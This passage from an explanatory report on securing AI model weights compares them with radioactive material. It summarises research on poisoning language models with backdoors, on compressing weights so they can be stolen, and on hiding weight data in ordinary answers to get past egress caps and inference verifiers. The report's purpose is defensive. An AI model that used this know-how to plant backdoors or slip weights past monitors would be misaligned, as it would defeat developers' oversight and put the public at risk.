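If one label serves as both $c$ and $i$, the conditions can both hold only when $x$ and $y$ have the same label. If the weights were at the high level and everything on the public web at the low level, the model would be safe from theft and corruption but useless, because it could neither learn from a web page nor answer a member of the public.

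### Separate labels and trusted checkpoints

One remedy is to label secrecy and trustworthiness separately, which allows two flows that a single label would rule out. Published software that the developer has tested and signed is public but trusted. It may flow into a weight enclave, which is secret and trusted, because its secrecy rises and its trustworthiness stays the same. Material from the enclave may also flow into a secret but untrusted area, where researchers can run risky experiments on it.

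Sandhu describes a scheme of this kind, by Steven Lipner, that separates the people who write programs from the people who use them in production. It needs only nine of the 192 possible combinations of labels.

For weights, separate labels solve only part of the problem, because they block the two flows that a developer most needs. Text from the public web is public and untrusted, so it is not allowed to flow into trusted weights. Public users are not allowed to receive an answer computed from the weights, because it starts out secret.

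The developer therefore also needs a trusted checkpoint, a component with permission to change labels. Thiergart and colleagues quote a NIST catalogue of security controls that includes "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" for this purpose. One checkpoint at the entrance examines outside text and relabels it as trusted if it passes, and another at the exit relabels an answer as public. Because each checkpoint is a deliberate exception to the rules, an unreliable one makes the whole system unreliable.

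Sandhu notes that the rules also do not cover covert channels, which are ways of signalling without writing to a file. No checkpoint stops these signals. For example, a program with access to secrets might make a shared computer busy and idle in a pattern, which a program at a lower level could read by timing its own work. Airflow has a comparable limit in a radiopharmacy, which also needs lead shielding because gamma rays cross a wall whichever way the air is moving.

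### What a data diode can do

A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A typical one is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing that can produce light, so even an attacker who controls all the software there cannot send a signal back along the fibre. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so engineers send extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

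A diode pointing into an enclave protects confidentiality by enforcing the Bell–LaPadula direction in hardware. Nothing can leave through it, but poisoned data can still come in. A diode pointing outward enforces Biba's direction and protects integrity, since nothing can enter through it, but secrets can still leave.

A model that serves users needs one diode for requests and another for answers, and together they carry data both ways, much like an ordinary cable. An attacker could send a request through the first that gets the model to hide secrets in what it sends through the second. Using two diodes does let the developer control and check each path separately. RAND's inference centre, which has one-way links between partitions, can benefit in this way, but the data crossing those links still needs to be checked.

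### Quarantine as a pressure sink

The SL5 draft's staging area for outside data resembles a pressure sink, because data flow in and, by default, go no further. Anything that the screening software flags or cannot process goes into quarantine, as does anything with an ambiguous result. Thiergart and colleagues apply the screening to text, images, audio, video and code, and suggest stricter thresholds for training data and for the code that runs the infrastructure.

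They also want developers to keep samples of the attacks they catch and to record which version of the detector screened which data. When detectors improve, staff can scan old data again. This helps most before a model trains on the data. Deleting poisoned text after training does not change the weights, and the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

The staging area acts as a sink only for the material that the screening catches. In a pharmacy, fans expel all the air that enters the sink, and nobody minds losing it. But a developer collects training data to use it, so most of what enters the staging area has to continue inward.

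### How little poison is enough

Data poisoning means planting harmful material in a model's training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Attackers can attempt this because developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training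 data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor.

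Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an AI agent run a command the attacker chose. They trained small models to operate a computer as agents, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data in the first stage of training and keeping every later stage clean. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, at 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the same model did so on 10.5 per cent.

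Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any single occasion. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8 per cent would produce the 92.7 per cent figure. But an agent in wide use may meet a trigger many times, and one success can be enough for an attacker. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect them.

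Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare trigger. The command still appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again within 32 tries, and never without the trigger. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower rate, 0.8 per cent. The result is evidence that a backdoor can persist with this little poison, but it doesn't reliably show how often the backdoor would work.

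Poisoned documents must also get into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the odds of this for text that outsiders add to web pages, by simulating the additions on stored copies of real pages. Only 3.4 per cent of pages had a suitable place for such text. Text-extraction software captured 71.9 per cent of the additions, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the standard cleaning filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent. Most attempts would therefore fail, but an attacker can compensate by making many of them.

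Findings conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that success rose steadily with model size. With the natural trigger, it rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 92.7 per cent for the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a milder bias, a preference for one company over its rival. After later training, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and their larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. The results may differ because of the behaviours, the training methods or the model sizes, since Graf and colleagues' largest model had only 1.3 billion weights. Neither group tested a model close to the size of a frontier model.

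### Why screening is harder than blowing air

A current of air pushes on every particle in its path, so it holds back an undescribed species of bacterium as well as a familiar one. Similarly, the filter on a technetium generator stops bacteria because they are too big for its pores. Air pressure does not stop microbes on a glove, so staff also disinfect surfaces. Screening software has no such physical force to rely on, so it has to recognise what it blocks.

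Ordinary cleaning filters barely distinguish poisoned comments from genuine ones. When Graf and colleagues put both through the same filters, 7.2 per cent of the genuine comments survived, against 5.5 per cent of the poisoned ones. The filters were removing low-quality pages, largely regardless of malice.

A purpose-built detector should do better, but any detector has limits. Cohen (1984) showed that no program can correctly identify every computer virus. A program could run the detector on itself and spread only if the verdict is "harmless". If the detector calls the program harmless, it spreads, and if the detector calls it a virus, it does nothing, so the verdict is wrong either way. Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was "isolationism". His proof concerns programs and does not carry over directly to training text, and an imperfect detector can still be useful. However,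 an attacker can often obtain the same filtering tools as the developer and revise the poison until it passes.

An attack needs so little poison that a detector has little room for error. If an attacker got 10,000 documents into the raw data, a filter would have to catch 99 per cent of them to reduce the number to 100, which was too few to work in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need "near-perfect recall", meaning they must miss almost nothing. They also found that the less conspicuous of the two kinds of poison they tried worked better.

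A pharmacist can read the pressure step from a gauge, but developers have no equivalent for screening. They can measure how many known attacks a detector catches, but this is weak evidence of how well it will catch new ones. Thiergart and colleagues list how to test and certify detectors as an open question.

For outgoing data, a developer does have something like air pressure. The SL5 draft's cap slows every outgoing byte regardless of content, and it works because the weights are much larger than the answers that need to leave. A cap on incoming data would not work against poison, because training data have to come in by the terabyte and a few megabytes of poison could pass under any cap that still allowed training. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used held about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 1.7 megabytes of text, while a trillion-weight model takes up over a million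 times as much.

Another way to treat all incoming text alike is to have a model rewrite every document before training. This would be closer to sterilising a medicine than to inspecting it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from crude poison, such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims got through, because a faithful rewrite preserves what a document claims.

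The remaining option is isolation, which a developer can partly achieve by preferring training sources of known origin, though using only those sources would mean giving up much of the public web. Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, and recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for instance by requiring human approval for risky commands.

That advice also matters for confidentiality. Microbes in a vial do not help radiation pass through the lead shielding, whereas a corrupted model could help someone steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a successful attack through incoming data could lead to theft of the weights, particularly once developers use models to review code and do other security work. A developer who relies on a model to keep weights from leaving therefore has to protect that model's training data as well.

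## Which protective properties of radioactive material does a file lack?

When a barrier fails in a radiopharmacy, the material's own properties still give the staff some help. A developer whose weights get past a barrier gets no such help, although a file has some useful properties that a vial lacks.

### Taking some leaves less behind

Suppose a vial holds 10 gigabecquerels of technetium-99m at 08:00, which means that 10 billion of its atoms decay every second. With a half-life $T$ of six hours, the activity after $t$ hours is

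$$A(t) = A_0 \times 2^{-t/T}$$

so the vial should hold 5 gigabecquerels at 14:00. If the dose calibrator reads 4.5, a tenth of the expected technetium is missing. A thief could not hide the loss by topping up the vial with salt water, because the calibrator measures radioactivity and not volume.

The shortfall may have an innocent cause, such as a spill or a wrong clock (4.5 would be the correct reading at 14:55). Staff must also allow for the doses they have drawn. If they drew 1 gigabecquerel at 10:00, it would have decayed to 0.63 by 14:00, so the vial should hold 4.37. Calibrators are typically accurate to within a few per cent, so a very small theft would go unnoticed.

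Copying a file of weights leaves the original's bits unchanged, because a computer only has to read the file to copy it. The original keeps the same size and the same checksum, a short number that software calculates from every bit of the file. Nothing is missing from the original, so even a better instrument could not detect the copying by measuring it.

A pharmacist's routine calibrator measurement can reveal theft from a vial, but the reading is the same whether or not the vial contains bacteria. A developer who routinely verifies a file's checksum can detect that someone has altered the file, but not that someone has copied it.

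### How inspectors account for plutonium

The strongest case of protection by measured balance is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert it to weapons. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

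where $P_B$ is the stock at the start of a period, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out, and $P_E$ is the stock that staff find at the end. The American regulator, the NRC, uses the same subtraction and calls the result the inventory difference. Another guide, the IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, applies such accounts to crimes at individual facilities.

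The table applies the equation to an imaginary plutonium store and to an imaginary store of drives, each holding one copy of the weights.

| Event | Opening stock | In | Out | Closing stock | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals plutonium | 100 kg | 20 kg | 30 kg | 90 kg | 0 |
| Someone steals 8 kg of plutonium | 100 kg | 20 kg | 30 kg | 82 kg | 8 kg |
| Someone steals a drive | 100 drives | 20 drives | 30 drives | 89 drives | 1 drive |
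| Someone copies a drive | 100 drives | 20 drives | 30 drives | 90 drives | 0 |

The method works on plutonium because an unrecorded theft leaves less material in the store than the records list. Copying a file removes nothing from the store and creates a new item elsewhere, so no count inside the store can reveal it. Counting drives is still worthwhile, since they are physical objects and a count will reveal a missing one.

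To account for copies, a developer would have to log every time a machine reads the file, but an attacker who controls the machine may be able to change the log. The developer would have no physical material to measure as a check on the log, whereas an inspector who suspects that a nuclear plant's operators have falsified their records can measure the plutonium.

Accounting has limits even for plutonium. The IAEA says material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for items that staff can count, such as fuel assemblies. For powders and liquids, it expects some discrepancy from measurement error, with a standard deviation of about 1 per cent at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium in a period, one standard deviation would be 8 kilograms. The agency calls that a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able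 to make a bomb. Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss of 8 kilograms or more about one time in six.

A plant could also replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site on the day of an inspection. Inspectors therefore use seals and surveillance as well as accounting records.

Researchers who want similar accounts for AI have mostly focused on chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and draws on the nuclear practice of recording who makes material and where it goes. Chips suit this purpose because a stolen chip is missing from where it was. But the comparison does not extend to the trained model, since there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights".

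### Decay and obsolescence

Decay limits how long a theft matters. After 24 hours, or four half-lives, about 6 per cent of the technetium remains, so a thief who took 10 gigabecquerels has about 0.6 left. After a week, about 37 becquerels remain, far less than the natural radioactivity of a human body. Decay also forces the pharmacy to make its medicines afresh every day.

A thief would do better to take a generator, because the molybdenum inside keeps producing technetium. According to Curium, a generator recovers 47 per cent of its maximum yield six hours after an elution and 95 per cent after 23 hours. But the molybdenum also decays, falling to 8 per cent of its initial activity after ten days and 0.05 per cent after thirty.

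Not all radioactive material offers this protection. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a thief could wait as long as necessary to use it.

Stolen weights stay intact for as long as someone maintains a copy, and lose value only as better models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train, RAND's figure for GPT-4, would cost about $10 million to match two years later, even if computing got no cheaper. The amount a thief saves by stealing the model would therefore also halve about every eight months, which is nearly a thousand times as long as technetium's half-life.

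A more important difference from radioactive decay is that after two years a stolen model can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. If it could help someone write malicious software then, it still can, and only better defences would make that help less dangerous. The weights may therefore lose their commercial value long before they stop being dangerous.

### Radiation as an alarm

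Based on Curium's figures, a vial holding 10 gigabecquerels emits about 8.9 billion gamma rays a second at technetium's main energy. A detector with a face of 100 square centimetres, one metre away, covers 100 ÷ (4π × 100²) of the surrounding sphere, so about 7 million of those rays would reach it each second. A detector at the door would easily pick up an unshielded vial. USP also refers to licence rules that require workers to wear dosimeters, which record their exposure. A supervisor who saw an unusually high reading could ask what the worker had been handling.

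But a thief can also use lead to hide the material from the detector. By Curium's figures, 2.7 millimetres of lead reduce the radiation a thousandfold, which would leave about 7,000 rays a second at the detector. Twice that thickness would leave about 7, too few to stand out from natural background radiation. The alarm is therefore good at catching mistakes and hurried thefts, but much less effective against someone who brings a lead pot.

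Weights on a drive emit nothing that identifies them. Working computers do emit faint radio signals, but these are more useful to an eavesdropper than to a guard. If a thief encrypts the file before sending it, its contents look like random data, and only the amount sent might arouse suspicion.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that centrifuges enriching uranium for weapons scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contrasts nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, with AI evaluators, whose tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

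A thief needs chips and electricity to run a stolen model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies power monitoring as a method governments could use now. Power monitoring could show that a building contains busy chips, but it would be unlikely to reveal whose weights they are running.

### Shielding, danger and the way out

A lead shield reduces harm in proportion to the radiation it stops, so if a thousandth gets through, the people behind it receive a thousandth of the dose. A barrier around model weights does not limit harm this way, because a thief who succeeds once in a thousand attempts has the whole model. Slow leaks also add up, since the stolen parts do not decay while the thief collects the rest. Someone who took two gigabytes a day from a two-terabyte file would have all of it in less than three years.

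Radioactive material can also injure a thief. A thief holding an unshielded 10-gigabecquerel vial in a bare hand would exceed the Nantes pharmacy's annual dose limit for workers' hands in under five minutes. This risk calls for caution but does little to deter theft, because the thief would feel nothing at the time and could shield the vial in a lead pot.

Used reactor fuel is far better protected, because it is so radioactive that anyone who wants its plutonium has to extract it by remote control behind heavy shielding. The IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium in used fuel into parts for a bomb would take one to three months, compared with seven to ten days for plutonium metal.

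Unlike radioactive material, weights do not harm the person who holds them, whether that person is a thief or an honest employee. A technician has a personal reason to put a radioactive vial back behind lead, but a researcher who leaves weights on a laptop, as Thiergart said some still did in 2025, suffers no ill effects. The danger is to other people, so the developer has to use rules and checks to give staff a reason to be careful.

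The vial also has to leave through a door or a hatch, so guards know where to look, whereas a file can leave through any network connection to a thief on another continent. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. A physical exit is the easiest of the missing properties to restore, because an air gap forces the thief to carry something out. Developers can also slow theft from connected systems by limiting how much data leaves.

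### Why nobody can recall a copy

USP's standard has a section on recalling faulty doses. A pharmacy can attempt a recall because each dose is a single object sent to a known place. Once the clinic returns the syringe, it no longer has the dose. If the clinic cannot find the syringe, the technetium will soon decay anyway.

A person who returns a drive of stolen weights may have kept another copy, and searching their computers cannot show that no copy exists elsewhere. Partial recovery also helps much less than it does with radioactive material. Recovering 99 of 100 stolen vials removes 99 per cent of the radioactivity, but a single missing copy of the weights is still a complete model, and whoever has it can make more. If investigators had a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 500 copies, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per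 cent.

Publication makes the problem worse, because the developer does not know who has the file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that developers can neither recall nor patch open-weight models after release, and that other people can remove or forge the data that record a model's origin. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a published model, the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

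The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material once it is used up, too diluted to be useful, or practically impossible to recover. Nobody could confirm that a leaked model had reached any such state.

This is a strong argument for keeping few copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how countries might monitor the use of powerful models, which works only if the monitors can see every running copy. It proposes keeping the weights in a few data centres and warns that this may be the only chance for such monitoring. A single leak would defeat the scheme, since the monitors would not know where the leaked copy was running.

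### What a file does better

Files have some advantages that radioactive material lacks. The most important is encryption, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. Each extra bit in a key halves the chance that one guess will be right, much as each half-value layer of lead halves the radiation. A 256-bit key corresponds to 256 layers, or nearly 6 centimetres of lead for technetium. Encryption is one digital barrier whose strength can be calculated, if the cipher has no undiscovered flaw and nobody steals the key. But a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, so encryption protects a stored model better than a running one.

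A developer can also split a key into shares that are useless alone. Suppose the key is a number $s$ from 0 to 10. Software picks another number $a$ at random from the same range and calculates

$$f(x) = s + ax \pmod{11}$$

where "mod 11" means taking the remainder after dividing by 11. One custodian receives $f(1)$ and another receives $f(2)$. If $s$ is 7 and $a$ is 3, their shares are 10 and 2. The custodian with 10 has learned nothing, because every possible key fits that share for some value of $a$. Together, the two custodians can subtract their shares to find $a$ and then work out $s$. Real keys are vastly larger, but the method is the same. A pharmacist cannot divide a vial this way, because half the technetium is still half as radioactive.

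Checks for alteration are also far more exact for files than for nuclear material. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent when a uranium enrichment plant balances its material accounts, and 25 per cent at a separate waste store. A cryptographic checksum, or hash, will almost certainly change if even one of the 16 trillion bits in a two-terabyte file changes. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) suggests that developers could attach a hash of the weights to each run so that users can tell a real model from an imitation, although users would have to trust the developer to report the hash faithfully. A matching hash also shows only that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, so it cannot reveal poisoning during training.

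Finally, a developer can erase weights without producing hazardous waste, whereas hospitals have to return their used generators or dispose of them under radiation rules. Destroying the only key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including any that a thief has taken. It does not affect copies that the thief has already decrypted.

### The know-how behind the file

Guarding the file does not protect the ideas that went into it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. For their July 2026 RAND report, they consulted 20 experts and catalogued 44 ways insights could get out. The experts considered routes through people, such as spies and careless conversations, highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

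An insight may take only a few sentences to explain. The report's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call, which no air gap or limit on outgoing data would have prevented.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. That person can, however, apply it to one model after another. The weights therefore resemble a dose, and the insight resembles a generator. Unlike a generator's output, an insight's value does not fall on a fixed schedule. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other researchers find the same thing, while others remain valuable for years.

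Much of the physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but controls on fissile material still help because a bomb needs kilograms of something that is very hard to make. Chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but they are a weaker bottleneck. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium is fairly stable, while the computing needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling about threefold a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, although it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier.

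The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is to divide insights into compartments, so that few people know enough to reproduce a whole system. This resembles splitting a key, except that one person's share may be valuable by itself. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff might live on site. A developer could reasonably protect its weights strongly and its insights much more lightly, but the reverse would not be sensible, because a thief could work out some of the insights from the weights.

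## Can engineering supply the missing properties?

Engineers have proposed substitutes for most of the protections that radioactive material has and model weights lack. These substitutes can slow a theft, make it easier to notice, or leave the thief with a file they cannot open. Technetium decays wherever it is, but each substitute depends on a component that the thief does not control.

### Limits on how much can leave

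An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It slows the theft of model weights because they are large. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying that file out would take 11.6 days, or about 17 hours if a thief first compressed it sixteenfold.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a cap on everything that leaves a weight enclave. The hardware passes data at a fixed rate whatever the software on either side is doing, so the cap still works if nobody notices the intruder. A developer would choose the rate $r$ from

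$$r = \frac{S}{T}$$

where $S$ is the smallest size to which a thief could compress the model and $T$ is how long the developer wants a theft to take. Suppose a one-terabyte model could shrink to 144 gigabytes and the developer wants to hold a thief up for three years. The cap is then about 1,500 bytes per second, or roughly 250 English words.

The draft depends on the stated assumption that the models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that need to leave. Where this is false, Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls. The assumption holds for an enclave that sends text to a few thousand researchers. If each receives 5,000 words a day, or 30 kilobytes, the cap of 1,500 bytes per second is enough for about 4,400 people.

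A cap on outgoing data is less useful for a public service. If a hundred million users each receive 5,000 words a day, the service sends out three terabytes daily, which is three times the size of the model. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would also let a thief take the whole model three times a day, or about 20 times a day in compressed form.

Even an internal enclave could need to send out more data than its cap allows, because AI research agents write much faster than people read. At about four bytes per token, the cap allows about 380 tokens per second, so eight agents writing 50 tokens per second each would use all of it. The draft therefore recommends doing more of the work inside the enclave. Software there could remove a model's reasoning and send out only its conclusions, or a strong model could send out a research plan for weaker models to follow.

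### Compressing the weights

How well a cap works depends on how far a thief can shrink the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) looked for the limit in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, and developers usually stop at about a quarter of the original size, but a thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later. The researchers therefore stored a rough approximation of the weights, then trained the damaged model a little more to restore its abilities.

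The original Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 56.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. After compression and repair, it scored 54.9 at 1.15 bits per weight and 48.4 at 0.58 bits. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, so the abilities came from the compressed file, not the repair.

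Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as sixteenfold compression from 16-bit weights, though it is closer to fourteenfold. A model already stored at one byte per weight would shrink only about sevenfold to reach 1.15 bits, which gives the figure of 144 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, a file that size would take 40 hours to transfer out, not 17.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 per cent to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per weight, and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. It lost more than the smaller model, but had only a twentieth of the repair training. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They based this on how close the compressed numbers stay to the originals, and did not test whether a model compressed that far still works. A developer setting a cap would be wise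 to assume that thieves will get below 1.15 bits per weight, but nobody knows how far below.

The researchers also estimated how long a theft from a public service would take if the thief had already broken into the servers and was hiding the weights in ordinary answers. The time in days is

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the data each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the thief controls, and $s$ is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion two-byte weights, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. The times below follow from those assumptions.

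| What users receive each day | Data per user | Time to take the full model | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

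If the chance of detection were 0.1 per cent each day, a thief limited to text would have a 0.25 per cent chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83 per cent chance with 32-fold compression. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They assume that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief moves, which is unrealistic for the fastest thefts. The small test model also began to lose its abilities at less than 32-fold compression.

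Still, the table suggests that what a service sends matters as much as compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on machines that send out only text, generating images and speech on separate machines, and setting strict upload limits. They had less success in changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also considered rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but found that a capable thief could get round this.

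### Compressing the answers

A developer can also compress the legitimate answers, which allows a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tried several ways of compressing text written by language models.

The simplest compression method is lossless. A language model predicts each token of a text, and a coding program uses few bits for tokens the model rated as likely. The receiver runs the same model to recover the text. This reduced real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size, with every original token counted at its full length in bits. Small add-ons trained on particular subjects lowered the figure to 9 per cent. Having a model rewrite its answers more briefly before compression reduced competition-maths answers to between 3 and 4 per cent, but the reader then gets a different text.

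At 9 per cent, a token takes up about one and a half bits. A cap of 1,500 bytes per second could then carry the output of about 160 agents instead of eight, which makes an enclave more practical. The public service with 100 million users, however, would still produce around 125 gigabytes of compressed text a day, nearly the size of the compressed model.

The method named in the paper's title goes further and is modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A weaker model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A stronger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each, because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions. By comparison, a full answer to a school maths problem took over 3,000 bits.

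The ten bits let Haiku solve 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right on the easier benchmarks, and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. Haiku could make much of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19.1 per cent of the school maths problems, compared with 23.3 per cent when Opus answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 per cent. Opus could also refer to the correct answer while it replied, which a model in normal use could not do. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little.

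Rinberg and colleagues propose putting the most capable model behind the tightest output cap and letting it send only answers that fit within it to a weaker model, which would write the replies to users. Those replies would be better than the weaker model's own but much worse than the stronger model's. The method is also untested on work without a clear right answer, such as giving advice. Thieves can use the same techniques to get more out of each bit. A cap that still lets useful answers out also cannot rule out distillation, which is training another model on those answers.

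### Checking answers for hidden weights

A pharmacist notices missing technetium by comparing the calibrator's reading with the one the decay formula predicts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), proposes a similar check on the data leaving a model. The verifier predicts what the model should have produced and compares it with what the server sent.

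This is possible because a language model's random choices can be reproduced. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. A thief who hides weights in an answer has to change some of its tokens, so it no longer matches the reproduced answer.

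In the proposed system, a server logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks a random sample and runs the model on it again. The model can process each finished answer in one pass and calculate what it would have chosen at every position, so checking an answer takes perhaps a third to a fifth of the compute needed to write it.

The difficulty is that two runs rarely agree perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add them, and chips working on different batches of requests add them in different orders. Now and then the tiny difference changes which token wins. In the experiments, this left the choice open at about 2 per cent of positions. The verifier therefore has to accept any token that a genuine run might plausibly have produced, and a thief can hide data in that freedom. If $A_t$ is the set of acceptable tokens at position $t$, the most that an answer can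 hide is

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits, where $|A_t|$ is the number of tokens in the set. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens with two acceptable choices at 20 positions and one everywhere else. It can hide 20 bits. Without the check, a thief with a free choice among 100,000 tokens could put nearly 17,000 bits into it.

Real verifiers need more tolerance than this, because their estimates of what is plausible are imperfect. Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with between 3 and 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, they limited hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry, which slows a thief at least 200-fold. The bound covers any way of hiding data in the accepted tokens, so it is stronger evidence than a list of attacks that a detector caught.

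The check also strengthens an egress limit. If the limit is one megabyte per second and a thief can hide stolen data in 0.5 per cent of the traffic, the thief can extract five kilobytes per second. At that rate, extracting a 144-gigabyte compressed model would take about 11 months.

Checking a small sample of messages can be enough if the thief hides data in many of them. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day. If 1 per cent of them carried hidden data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 that did. But the thief must not know which messages the verifier will choose, or the thief will hide the data in the others.

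Verification also works only if the thief can't reach the verification server or the logs, and has no other way to get the weights out, such as signalling through the timing of answers or walking off with a drive. The server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the developer another copy to guard. It could sit behind an air gap for most of the day and check in batches, though this would delay any alarm. Prompts designed to make the model's choices less predictable might also raise the hidden share, a question Rinberg and colleagues leave open.

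The false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. At the volume of a large service, that difference could determine whether a security team can investigate the alarms. A mathematical proof that the server ran the right model would avoid this uncertainty, but for models of the Llama 2 generation it took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

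Detection alone also does not stop the theft. If staff only read a report the next morning, the weights hidden in the previous day's answers have already left. The developer could hold back each answer until it passes the check, which would add a delay, or slow down accounts with many suspicious tokens.

### Marking each copy

A watermark in the weights can help trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues encoded a 128-bit message by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. The message can record when the developer made a copy and which server it was for. If each server's copy has a different mark, a leaked copy shows which server it came from. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip.

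The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, with every bit of the message still readable. This was a mild test, because repairing a compressed model in the same study took between 50 million and a billion tokens, and compression itself alters every weight. The study did not test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

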